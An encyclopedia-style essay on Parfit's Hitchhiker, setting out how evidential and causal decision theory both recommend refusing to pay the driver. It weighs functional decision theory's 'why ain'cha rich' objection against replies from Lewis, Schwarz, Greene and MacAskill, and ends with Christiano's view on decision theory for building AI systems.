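# Parfit's Hitchhiker as an objection to evidential and causal decision theory

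## What happens in Parfit's Hitchhiker, and what do the two theories advise?

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city in return for money that she can hand over only once they arrive, and the driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they promise. Once the hitchhiker is safe in the city, she has nothing to gain by paying. But if she would not pay, the driver will probably see this and leave without her. The case is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who published a milder version in 1984. It is now used as an objection to the two standard theories of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory, because both recommend keeping the money.

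### The story and its versions

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell the story with numbers. It runs in this order:

1. The driver offers a ride into the city, on condition that the hitchhiker goes to a cash machine on arrival and gives him 1,000 dollars.
2. The hitchhiker promises to pay.
3. The driver, who has no way to enforce the promise, judges whether it is a lie. He is right 99% of the time.
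4. If he believes her, he takes her to the city. If he does not, he leaves her to die, which she counts as a loss of 1,000,000 dollars.
5. In the city, the hitchhiker stands at the cash machine and either pays or walks away.

By step 5 the driver has done his part, and nothing the hitchhiker does can put her back in the desert.

The story tests theories of rational choice only under certain assumptions, which *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) spells out. The hitchhiker cares only about getting home and paying as little as possible, so neither gratitude nor keeping promises has any value for her. She cannot bind herself in advance, and the driver cannot make refusal cost her 1,000 dollars or more. A reader who feels that she would pay out of decency is imagining a hitchhiker who wants other things. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, grants in a note that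 you would keep your promise because you are honest, but asks whether you would survive if you were perfectly selfish and followed whatever you take to be the correct principle of choice. The driver in that version is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for studying facial expressions.

Parfit's original case had a different purpose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car has broken down in the desert at midnight and that the only other driver there is a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for driving him home, payable on arrival. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. In this version, Parfit spends the night in the desert and nobody dies.

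Parfit was discussing the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. He calls people "never self-denying" if they never do what they believe will be worse for them, and he uses the desert case to show that being never self-denying can itself be bad for you. His earlier example was Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression, but who would be even unhappier if she cared less and found her work boring. That example depends on measuring a person's good by her happiness. Someone who measures it by the fulfilment of desires can reply that the overwork is good for Kate, since good books are what she most wants. Parfit gives the desert case for people who would reply this way.

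Parfit also considers whether the stranded man could just decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise. This decision would be better for him, since the stranger would then trust him. Parfit answers that the man knows paying will be worse for him once he is home, and knows that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what will be worse for him. So he knows he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can make the decision, he must believe that he will not remain never self-denying. This concedes that he would be better off with another disposition, or standing tendency to act, of a kind that other people may be able to detect.

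Later writers took the case out of this setting. The AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, describes it as "a problem for testing decision theories", and most of the writers discussed here use it that way. This raises the question of what exactly the driver has to detect. In Parfit's telling, it is the traveller's belief that he will break his word. Greene sets this beside two similar cases. In one, which the philosopher David Gauthier adapted from a passage of David Hume's, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. One will help with the early harvest only if he expects help with the late one, and each farmer is aware of the other's disposition. In the other, from John Broome, a shepherd would do well to promise a wolf his juiciest lamb in return for safe passage, and the wolf can tell what the shepherd intends.

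Greene argues that all three writers are wrong about what the driver needs to detect. Beliefs, dispositions and intentions can all change between the rescue and the payment. If the driver saw that the hitchhiker sincerely expected to pay, but thought she would change her mind at the cash machine, he would have no reason to stop for her. He needs a reliable prediction of what she will do, and reading her face is one way to get it. This seems right, and it means that the case does not depend on whether human lie detectors are plausible.

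### Expected utility and the two theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act $a$, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability on the supposition that the agent does $a$, and add up the products:

$$EU(a) = \sum_i P_a(o_i)\, U(o_i)$$

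The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing after hard study has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she has fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

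EDT and CDT disagree about the supposition hidden in $P_a$. According to EDT, you should choose the act that gives the highest expected utility once you condition on doing it and on all you know. If $x$ stands for everything the agent has observed, then

$$P_a(o_i) = P(o_i \mid a, x) \quad \text{(EDT)}$$

According to CDT, you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares write this with an operator that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

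$$P_a(o_i) = P(o_i \mid do(a), x) \quad \text{(CDT)}$$

The operator $do(a)$ sets the act to $a$, revises whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of supposing that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who supposes this evidentially adds it to what she already knows, including that Hitler never used such weapons, and infers that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Someone who supposes it causally asks what would have happened if Germany had got the weapons, and concludes that Hitler would probably have used them.

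The difference does not affect the student's choice, because studying itself improves the chance of passing. It matters when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind in 1960. An agent has two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. He put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

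EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. Taking only that box is strong evidence that it is full, so the act has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque one is empty, so that act has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot change what the predictor did earlier. If the opaque box is full with probability $p$, taking it alone has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000p$, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. CDT recommends taking both because the second value is higher for every $p$. Philosophers have disagreed for over half a century about whether this is the right choice.

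In another variant of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is opened before the agent chooses. Greene finds this variant in a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper and calls it an "open" Newcomb problem. Suppose the agent sees the million. CDT still recommends taking both boxes. EDT now agrees, because it conditions on everything the agent knows. She already knows the box is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. She gets 1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and 1,000,000 if she leaves the small sum.

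Greene points out, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, that the hitchhiker's choice has the same structure. The rescue corresponds to the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the 1,000 dollars behind. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers want to pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect the framing is responsible, because death in the desert is vivid and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life.

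### Why both theories recommend refusing

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker is already alive and in the city, so paying has a utility of −1,000 and refusing has a utility of 0.

For a follower of CDT, the argument is that paying has no good effects. The driver made his decision hours ago in the desert, and money handed over now cannot cause a rescue that has already taken place. For a follower of EDT, the argument is that paying brings no good news. She can see the city around her, so the probability that the driver rescued her is 1 whether she pays or not. All she would learn from finding that she had paid is that she is 1,000 dollars poorer. (There is one technical proviso. She must give some probability, however small, to refusing, since nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.)

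This makes the hitchhiker a harder case for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where following EDT at least leads to the million. In the desert, learning that she would pay would have been excellent news for her. But EDT evaluates paying at the time she chooses, when she already knows she has been rescued.

A hitchhiker who follows either theory, and is clever enough to predict her own choices, knows in the desert that she won't pay once she reaches the city. So her promise to pay is a lie, and the driver notices 99 times in 100.

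### What the hitchhiker can expect in the desert

Take the same story from the other end, before the driver has made up his mind, and compare two policies. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each situation one might come to be in. One hitchhiker's policy is to pay if she reaches the city. Another's is to promise and then refuse. The figures of Yudkowsky and Soares give the following:

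| Policy | Driver judges rightly (99%) | Driver judges wrongly (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescue, then payment: −1,000 | Death: −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Refuse | Death: −1,000,000 | Free ride: 0 | −990,000 |

The payer's total is 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990, and most of that comes from the small chance that the driver wrongly takes her for a liar. The refuser's total is 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000. Being a payer is therefore better by 979,010.

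The driver does not have to be anywhere near this good. Let $q$ be his accuracy. The payer expects $-1{,}000q - 1{,}000{,}000(1-q)$ and the refuser expects $-1{,}000{,}000q$, so the payer does better whenever

$$q > \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.5003$$

That is an accuracy of about 50.03%, barely better than a coin toss. At exactly 50%, the hitchhiker's honesty makes no difference to her chance of rescue, and the payer is worse off by an expected 500 because she pays the 1,000 fee half the time. But at 60%, the payer expects −400,600 and the refuser −600,000. Arbital argues, without the algebra, that being a payer is better if the driver is fairly good at reading faces and you value a sizeable shift in your chance of survival at more than 1,000 dollars.

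The table assumes that the driver is equally accurate with truths and with lies, that he leaves behind everyone he judges to be lying, and that he takes everyone else. The story doesn't specify this. "Detects lies with 99% accuracy" might mean only that he catches 99 liars in 100, which doesn't settle how often he disbelieves an honest person. If he never doubted an honest hitchhiker, the payer would lose only 1,000. If he took everybody for a liar, both hitchhikers would die, whatever their policies.

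To allow for unequal accuracy, let $t$ be the chance that he believes a truthful promise and $l$ the chance that he catches a lie. The payer does better when

$$(t + l - 1) \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000t$$

The bracket on the left is the payer's chance of rescue minus the refuser's. So paying is the better policy if the extra chance of living is worth more than the fee she can expect to pay. This condition still holds easily with a suspicious driver who believes only half of honest people but catches 99% of liars.

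### Two readings of the result

Refusing comes out ahead by 1,000 if we compare acts in the city, but paying comes out ahead by 979,010 if we compare policies in the desert. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about what follows from the refusers' deaths.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the failure claim, which is that the hitchhiker's death shows EDT and CDT to be mistaken about rational choice. They judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers can expect, and they favor a rival, functional decision theory, on which the hitchhiker should pay. They write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents," referring to agents who would take the extra 1,000 dollars after seeing the million.

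According to the relevance claim, EDT and CDT are right about which act is best for the agent now, given what she knows, but that is not the question that matters in such cases. On this view, a hitchhiker who has reached the city does better to keep her money, but her survival depended on what the driver could foresee about her while she was still in the desert. Parfit took a similar line about the Self-interest Theory. He held that it does not fail in its own terms, even though it implies that paying the reward is irrational. The theory does not imply that people should be never self-denying, and if that disposition is bad for them, it implies that they should get rid of it if they can.

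## Does dying in the desert show that a theory of rational choice is wrong?

The failure claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, followers of EDT and CDT predictably do worse than people who would pay.
2. They do worse because of what they would choose in the city.
3. A correct theory of rational choice would not make its followers do worse in this way.
4. So EDT and CDT are both mistaken.

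An older version of this argument comes from Newcomb's problem, where philosophers call it "why ain'cha rich?", after a taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers. *Richness and rationality* (2018) formulates it as the claim that CDT is inadequate because its followers make decisions that foreseeably leave them worse off than people who decide in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in favor of a rival, functional decision theory (FDT), on which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever someone runs it or accurately predicts it. They think everyone can agree that it would be great news to hear that your beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. It would be strange, in their view, if some other theory were correct and you had to hide its textbooks from her.

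### Worse off than whom?

Premise 1 assumes that the hitchhiker is right about the driver. The payer's expected utility in the desert is higher by 979,010, but that doesn't show that her beliefs about him are true. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes this point about Robert Nozick's 1969 statement of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. Her confidence doesn't determine anyone's actual winnings, so to say who gets rich, we have to imagine a situation in which her beliefs are true. Likewise, if the driver is in fact guessing, refusers die no more often than payers do. Stipulating that he is as accurate as the hitchhiker thinks seems harmless, because nobody would blame a theory of choice for a false belief about drivers.

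The premise also depends on which people we compare. Suppose that 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers each meet a driver who is right 99% of the time. About 9,900 payers reach the city and pay 1,000 dollars each. About 100 refusers reach it and keep their money. Among those who reach the city, the refusers are better off by 1,000 dollars each. Among everyone who was in the desert, about 9,900 refusers die, compared with about 100 payers.

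Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections, relies on comparing the theories at the moment of choice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that someone who can see a million dollars in the box does better by following CDT than by following FDT. He grants that FDT's followers do better in another sense, because other people's predictions about them put them in better situations.

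But a comparison at the moment of choice can mislead. One example is a case that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) designed as a counterexample to EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay a dollar to make sure that any later light is red too. He then forgets the round. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

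EDT recommends paying. A red light is weaker evidence of torture if John may have rigged it himself, so paying makes torture look less likely to him. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar, because paying does not affect the coin.

We can now count the moments at which a prisoner sees red. Given the numbers in the case, about 87% of these moments belong to prisoners who face torture if all of them pay, compared with 90% if none do. The payers therefore seem luckier at the moment of choice, but the captors torture half the prisoners either way, and the payers also lose money. The comparison is misleading because paying changes how often people appear in the sample. A similar problem arises at the cash machines, where the sample contains nearly all the payers and hardly any of the refusers. So it seems fairer to count from the desert, and on that count premise 1 is true of this story.

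The answer is less clear over a whole lifetime. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get as much utility as possible over its life. The best decision rule to install depends on the situations the agent will face and on what it cares about. Schwarz says that for a world like ours, he would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. A hitchhiker who hates cheating people would pay while following CDT, and so she would live.

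But caring about others wouldn't always save the hitchhiker. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene imagines one who wants whatever is best for everyone, counted impartially. Her death would be the worst outcome, but once she is in the city, the best thing she can do with the 1,000 dollars is to give it to someone other than the driver. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. To survive, she would have to care about paying this debt in particular, or about keeping promises, and then she would no longer be the hitchhiker of the story.

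### The choice that the dead never make

David Lewis, a philosopher who defended CDT, replied to the one-boxers' taunt that two-boxers are poor because they chose badly. He argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) that nothing two-boxers could have chosen would have made them rich, because the million was already unavailable by the time they chose.

This reply fits the hitchhiker even better than Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer at least gets to take both boxes. If the driver is perfect, a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay dies in the desert without ever making the choice for which people blame her theory. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred makes that choice, and she gets a free ride. So everyone who follows the advice of EDT and CDT at the cash machine gains by it, and the refusers who die never have the chance to follow it.

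One of Schwarz's readers argued in a comment under the post that this counts against CDT. If predictions are perfect, a follower of CDT can never face a full box, so it makes no sense to credit her theory with the money she would take from it. Schwarz answered that his predictors are only very reliable, so the situation can arise. The reader has a point about the perfect driver, because no one who would refuse to pay reaches the city, and so no one has an extra 1,000 dollars that could be weighed against the deaths.

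None of this seems to refute premise 2. Suppose that a bank turns down an applicant because it can tell that she would default. She never defaults, since she never gets the loan, but she was still turned down because of what she would have done, which is all that premise 2 requires. The complaint does differ from the usual "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which is about decisions that leave people worse off. The dead hitchhiker made no such decision about paying. She was harmed by being someone who would follow the theory, in front of a driver who could tell. A defender of CDT can admit this and still ask why it should count against the act of refusing to pay.

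### Does the driver reward irrationality?

Lewis said that two-boxers end up poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Gibbard and Harper had said something similar in 1978. Greene thinks all three meant only that the predictor rewards people for one-boxing, and that one-boxing happens to be irrational. The stronger claim, that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, would be false, because the predictor doesn't care whether anyone is rational.

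Gibbard and Harper also pointed out that followers of EDT end up poor too in the open Newcomb problem, so they can't taunt others for being poor. This is a good answer to someone who defends EDT by citing its followers' riches, but it fails in the hitchhiker case, where the accusers follow neither EDT nor CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a comparison that helps with the modest version. They describe "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor paid exactly the people who follow this rule, they would get rich, but nobody would conclude that the rule was rational. A defender of CDT can say the same about one-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we already know the alphabetical rule is bad, because it gives terrible advice in nearly every other problem. "This problem rewards irrationality" may then explain its one success, but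 it can't serve as an argument against a new theory when the rationality of that theory's advice is in dispute.

The driver's motive makes it even harder to argue that the case is rigged. He wants 1,000 dollars and doesn't care whether the hitchhiker pays out of gratitude, because she accepts FDT, or because she has never thought about the matter. His behavior isn't odd either, since a driver who followed CDT, cared only about money and expected none from her would also drive on. The hitchhiker would then die because both of them did what CDT recommends.

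Lewis's modest point still holds. If refusing to pay is rational, then the driver rewards people for something irrational, and rational people do badly when they meet him. This position is consistent, but it gives no reason to believe that refusing is rational. Greene advises people who hold it to accept that rational agents end up worse off here and to stop blaming the predictor.

### Fair problems

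Premise 3 is too strong. No theory, including FDT, can protect its followers from a demon who kills everyone who follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and mention a mind reader who gives people a million dollars because they follow EDT. They would restrict the premise to what they call "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand.

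The restriction relies on a distinction between rewarding a decision procedure and rewarding a predicted act. If Newcomb's predictor scanned a woman's brain and left the box empty because it found that she followed CDT, this would be unfair. But the predictor only forecasts whether she will take one box, regardless of how she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference matters because you might argue that people have no say in which procedure they use, but it is much harder to argue that they have no say in what they do.

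The driver passes this test, since he responds only to whether the hitchhiker will pay. But "behavior" has to include what she would have done if rescued, because otherwise the test cannot apply to the hitchhikers who die. The draft that Schwarz refereed covered this with the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior".

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness, and they describe one obstacle in a footnote. A game could punish anyone who does the same thing as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on acts, so the game ought to be fair. Yet the original agent always loses, because she always does what her copy does, while followers of EDT and CDT may win. Intuitively the game is unfair to her, and we should compare her result with that of a CDT follower who plays against a copy of herself. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know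 how to find the matching game in general. They have not been able to think of an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though this is weaker evidence for FDT than it would be if they could say exactly which problems are fair.

More basically, Schwarz objects that it is unclear what it means for the outcome to "depend only on" the agent's behavior. If it means that her behavior is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means something closer to causation, a defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

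This objection seems right, and it applies to the hitchhiker too. At the cash machine, the driver's decision is as far outside her control as the contents of the box. Anyone who calls the driver fair because her fate "depends on" whether she pays has already assumed which kind of dependence matters. His ordinary motives may still make it natural to call him fair, but a defender of CDT has not accepted any premise that implies the failure claim.

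### Newcomb's Revenge

A theory that does well in Newcomb's problem may do badly with a different predictor. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a variant called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same, but a demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original problem. The demon put a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take only one.

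Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including followers of FDT, because the demon does not care what they do now. If the predictions are correct, the payoffs are:

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Nobody can do well in both problems. If an agent is equally likely to face either one, the one-boxer expects 500,500 dollars and the two-boxer expects 501,000. One-boxers expect more only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the cases. Schwarz sees no reason to think it does, since the two stories are equally far-fetched.

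Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma. They had considered a mind reader who does much the same as Schwarz's demon, and set her aside for this reason. Schwarz finds Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge completely analogous, because both demons pay people for a tendency, to take one box in the first case and two in the second. But Newcomb's predictor pays for an act that the agent is about to perform, while the demon in Newcomb's Revenge pays for one that she may never have occasion to perform. This difference doesn't obviously make the second demon unfair if we want to know which kind of person does better over a lifetime.

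To build a hitchhiker version, we would need a second driver who rescues only travelers who would cheat the first one. It is hard to see why anyone would do this. A commenter on Schwarz's post said that, in general, people often offer trust because of someone's character, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that situations where people offer such trust are common only if we assume that people want simple things like money, whereas they also care about integrity and their reputation. But even if the commenter is right about demons, it follows only that payers do better with our mix of drivers, since refusers would do better with a different mix.

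### Judging theories by their success

Greene accepts that success depends on circumstances but still thinks we should judge decision theories by it. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who varies the treatment, holds other things fixed, and sees who recovers. A decision theorist can do the same in thought experiments, but has to decide what to vary. If we vary the act at the cash machine and hold fixed everything the act does not cause, refusing always leaves the hitchhiker 1,000 dollars richer. If we vary the theory she follows when she sets out, whether she is rescued also varies, and theories that recommend paying do far better. On this account, the dispute is about what to vary, not how to calculate expected utility. The hitchhiker case supports Greene on this point, because EDT and CDT calculate expected utility differently and she dies whichever she follows.

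Greene argues for varying theories on the grounds that lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if being rational did too. So if we fix people's goals and make them equal in ability, belief and luck, those who still tend to do best should be the most rational. He finds support in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer heads or tails, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. But most people say heads, so they win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

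Greene also needs to exclude demons who kill followers of a particular theory, so he requires that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. If someone has poisoned all the patients who took a flu treatment, he says, the treatment is no worse for losing to a placebo. His requirement is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness, but the two differ on Newcomb's Revenge. The demon in that case responds to what people would do in another problem, whatever theory they follow, so the case seems to count by Greene's standard. He can accept this because he suspects that no theory is best across all acceptable problems. For him, the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem.

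The simplest answer to Greene is that rationality is primarily a property of choices, and a theory is correct if it picks out the right ones. Most contributors to the book in which his paper appeared take this view, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. On this view, a theory could pick out the right choices and still be bad to follow in front of a driver who can see that you follow it. Schwarz similarly answers that averages over a population are the wrong test. He would rather take a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to be in them, and compare how well followers of each theory do in each problem. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, since they keep the 1,000 dollars whenever they have the chance. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove that his test is better.

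Greene's choice of when his experiment begins also raises a difficulty. He has it start when the agent can adopt a theory, to capture all the effects of adopting it. If a predictor made a forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and Greene says that we are then studying something other than how well theories work. Consider a hitchhiker who had no theory in the desert, got a lift because she seemed honest, and adopts a theory in the queue for the cash machine. Nothing she adopts now can affect the rescue, so it seems that a theory that recommends refusing to pay serves her best. By the same test, another rescued hitchhiker behind her in the queue, who adopted her theory years ago, should pay. They have the same options and the same money at stake, so it is hard to believe that what each ought to do depends on when she adopted a theory.

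Some defenders of CDT prefer to keep the link between rationality and riches but measure the riches differently. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents a debate between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe ends up with a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have. If this means what a person's own choices add, a hitchhiker who refuses to pay at the cash machine is 1,000 dollars ahead of one who pays. The rescue is not credited to either of them, because the driver had already provided it.

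## Are causal and evidential decision theory answering a different question?

Chloe's accounting leaves out the rescue, which mattered far more to the hitchhiker than 1,000 dollars. A defender of EDT or CDT can admit this and say that the rescue is relevant to a different question. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker can ask which act is best now. In the desert, before the driver decides, she can ask which commitment would be best if she could make one. Long before the journey, her parents could have asked what kind of person to raise, just as an engineer might ask what kind of agent to build.

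EDT and CDT rank the acts that are open to an agent when she chooses. Making a commitment is also an act, and so is raising a child, so both theories apply to these as well. If the driver has not yet formed a judgment, the three theories give these answers:

| Question | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act is best for someone already in the city? | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Which commitment is best for someone in the desert, if she can make one? | To pay | To pay | To pay, though she would pay anyway |
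| Which kind of agent is it best to be, raise or build? | A payer | A payer | A payer |

In the desert, a follower of CDT can reason that a commitment to pay will change what the driver sees in her face, and so cause him to rescue her. A follower of EDT can reason that learning she had made such a commitment would be excellent news. Using Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, either should be willing to give up anything less than 979,010 to make the commitment, since that is the difference in expected utility between someone who will pay and someone who will refuse. Parents and engineers can reason in the same way about the agents they raise or build.

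For CDT, this depends on her committing early enough to affect the driver. Suppose he ignores her face and relies on a report that a psychologist wrote about her when she was a child. Nothing she does in the desert can change the report, so CDT gives her no reason to commit.

The strongest form of the relevance claim rests on the fact that, with the ordinary driver, the theories disagree only about what to do in the city. In the desert, EDT and CDT both imply that the hitchhiker should become a payer if she can, but the story assumes that she can't. In the city, nobody loses by following either theory. She dies because of what the driver can see about her, and both theories imply that she would be better off if he saw something else. On this view, we shouldn't expect a theory of the best act to describe the best kind of person to be when other people treat you according to the kind of person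 you are.

### What a decision theory evaluates

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) defends something close to this with two distinctions from moral philosophy. One concerns what he calls evaluative focal points, the things that a theory assesses as good or bad, right or wrong. These are usually acts, but a theory can also assess characters, motives, dispositions, beliefs or sets of rules, some directly and others only indirectly. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for instance, assesses sets of rules by their consequences, and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. An act can therefore be right on Hooker's view even if another act would have had better consequences.

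MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes something right, from a decision procedure, which people use to make up their minds. His example is chess, where the winner is whoever checkmates the opponent first. A player who kept only this in mind would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but may also think that people should almost never lie, and should not calculate whether a particular lie would do some good.

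MacAskill asks what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they write that FDT gets the most utility, and he finds several different measures in their paper. Sometimes they compare how followers of each theory fare, and sometimes how much an agent would get on average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. In one passage they defend an agent who accepts a low payoff in her actual situation because her choice does well in situations she is not in. MacAskill thinks they are most often looking for the theory that would give an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she used it to make decisions. If so, they are looking for the best decision procedure and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. EDT and CDT are criteria of rightness that assess acts directly, so he concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" and that it is odd to compare the three as rivals.

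He also doubts that FDT would win a contest between procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that it would be great news to hear that your daughter follows FDT, but MacAskill answers that this depends on what you already know. Suppose that long-dead predictors have filled the boxes she will choose from. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the opaque ones, but CDT if he knew and she didn't. Similarly, while the hitchhiker's parents have no news of her, they should hope that she is a payer. If she rings them from the city, and they care only about how things go for her, they should hope that she keeps the money.

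MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a real person wouldn't resemble any of these theories. Nobody has time to consider every possible act and every way the world might be, so MacAskill relies on rough rules and is glad he does.

The remark about different games may misdescribe what FDT's defenders are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) introduces EDT and CDT as the leading theories of rational action and offers FDT as a solution to counterexamples to both. These writers clearly mean to say which acts are rational. MacAskill's criticism seems stronger as a point about their evidence. If followers of FDT live longer and richer lives, that supports a claim about which procedure to use, but showing which act is rational at the cash machine takes a further argument.

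As an alternative, MacAskill proposes Global CDT, which applies one standard to everything. The right act is the one that causes the most expected utility, and the same goes for character and any other focal point. He mentions Parfit's Hitchhiker as a case this handles well. On this view, it is right to be someone who pays, because drivers rescue such people, and it is right to refuse to pay once you are in the city.

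No hitchhiker can satisfy both verdicts, since anyone with the right character will pay at the cash machine, which is the wrong act. MacAskill accepts this. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" because only the act is irrational, while the disposition that leads to it is rational. Global CDT is therefore consistent, but it has the awkward implication that the rescued hitchhiker must think she is making a mistake as she hands over the money.

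### What decision theory is for

In an interview, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separated two disputes that people often treat as one. The first is between causal and evidential reasoning, and he thinks nearly everyone is fairly uncertain about it. The second is about updateless evaluation, which means ranking policies by their expected utility before a given observation and still following the best one after it. An updateless hitchhiker pays in the city because paying was part of the best policy in the desert. Christiano thinks much of the disagreement about updateless evaluation is semantic, because people differ over what decision theory is for, which questions interest them and how to use words like "right".

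People who build AI systems want to know how they should program a machine to make decisions. Christiano claims that there is no real disagreement about this question. He says causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that follows CDT, because building one would have bad consequences. The argument is the same as in the table above. Building a machine is an act, and if other agents can tell how the machine will behave, the effects of building it include how they treat it. Christiano also says most causal decision theorists would agree that if they had the power to stop doing what is right, they should use it.

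He offered no survey to support this, and he acknowledged that philosophers don't think much about how to build machines. A participant in a 2019 online discussion who leaned towards CDT did say that they wouldn't want AI systems to follow it consistently, and they didn't think the few other people they knew who favored CDT wanted this either. But Schwarz is an exception, since the agent he would build for a world like ours follows CDT and cares about others. Schwarz and Christiano might still agree about how the machine should behave in front of the driver, but they would disagree about whether to achieve this by changing its decision theory or its preferences.

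Christiano's advice also goes further than his diagnosis might suggest. As a first approximation, he recommends considering both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that you would make it. If you are wondering whether to reveal something a friend told you in confidence, you should consider that she wouldn't have told you if she had expected you to reveal it. This is advice about what to do now, after she has told you. Applied to the hitchhiker, it favors paying, while CDT recommends against paying whatever we take the purpose of decision theory to be.

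In the same 2019 discussion, the participant who leaned towards CDT suggested that "CDT" can refer to either a principle or a procedure. Under the principle, a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. The procedure is to make only decisions that satisfy this principle. Philosophers who defend CDT usually mean the principle. They can consistently deny that anyone should adopt the procedure, because adopting it is itself a decision and may have bad effects.

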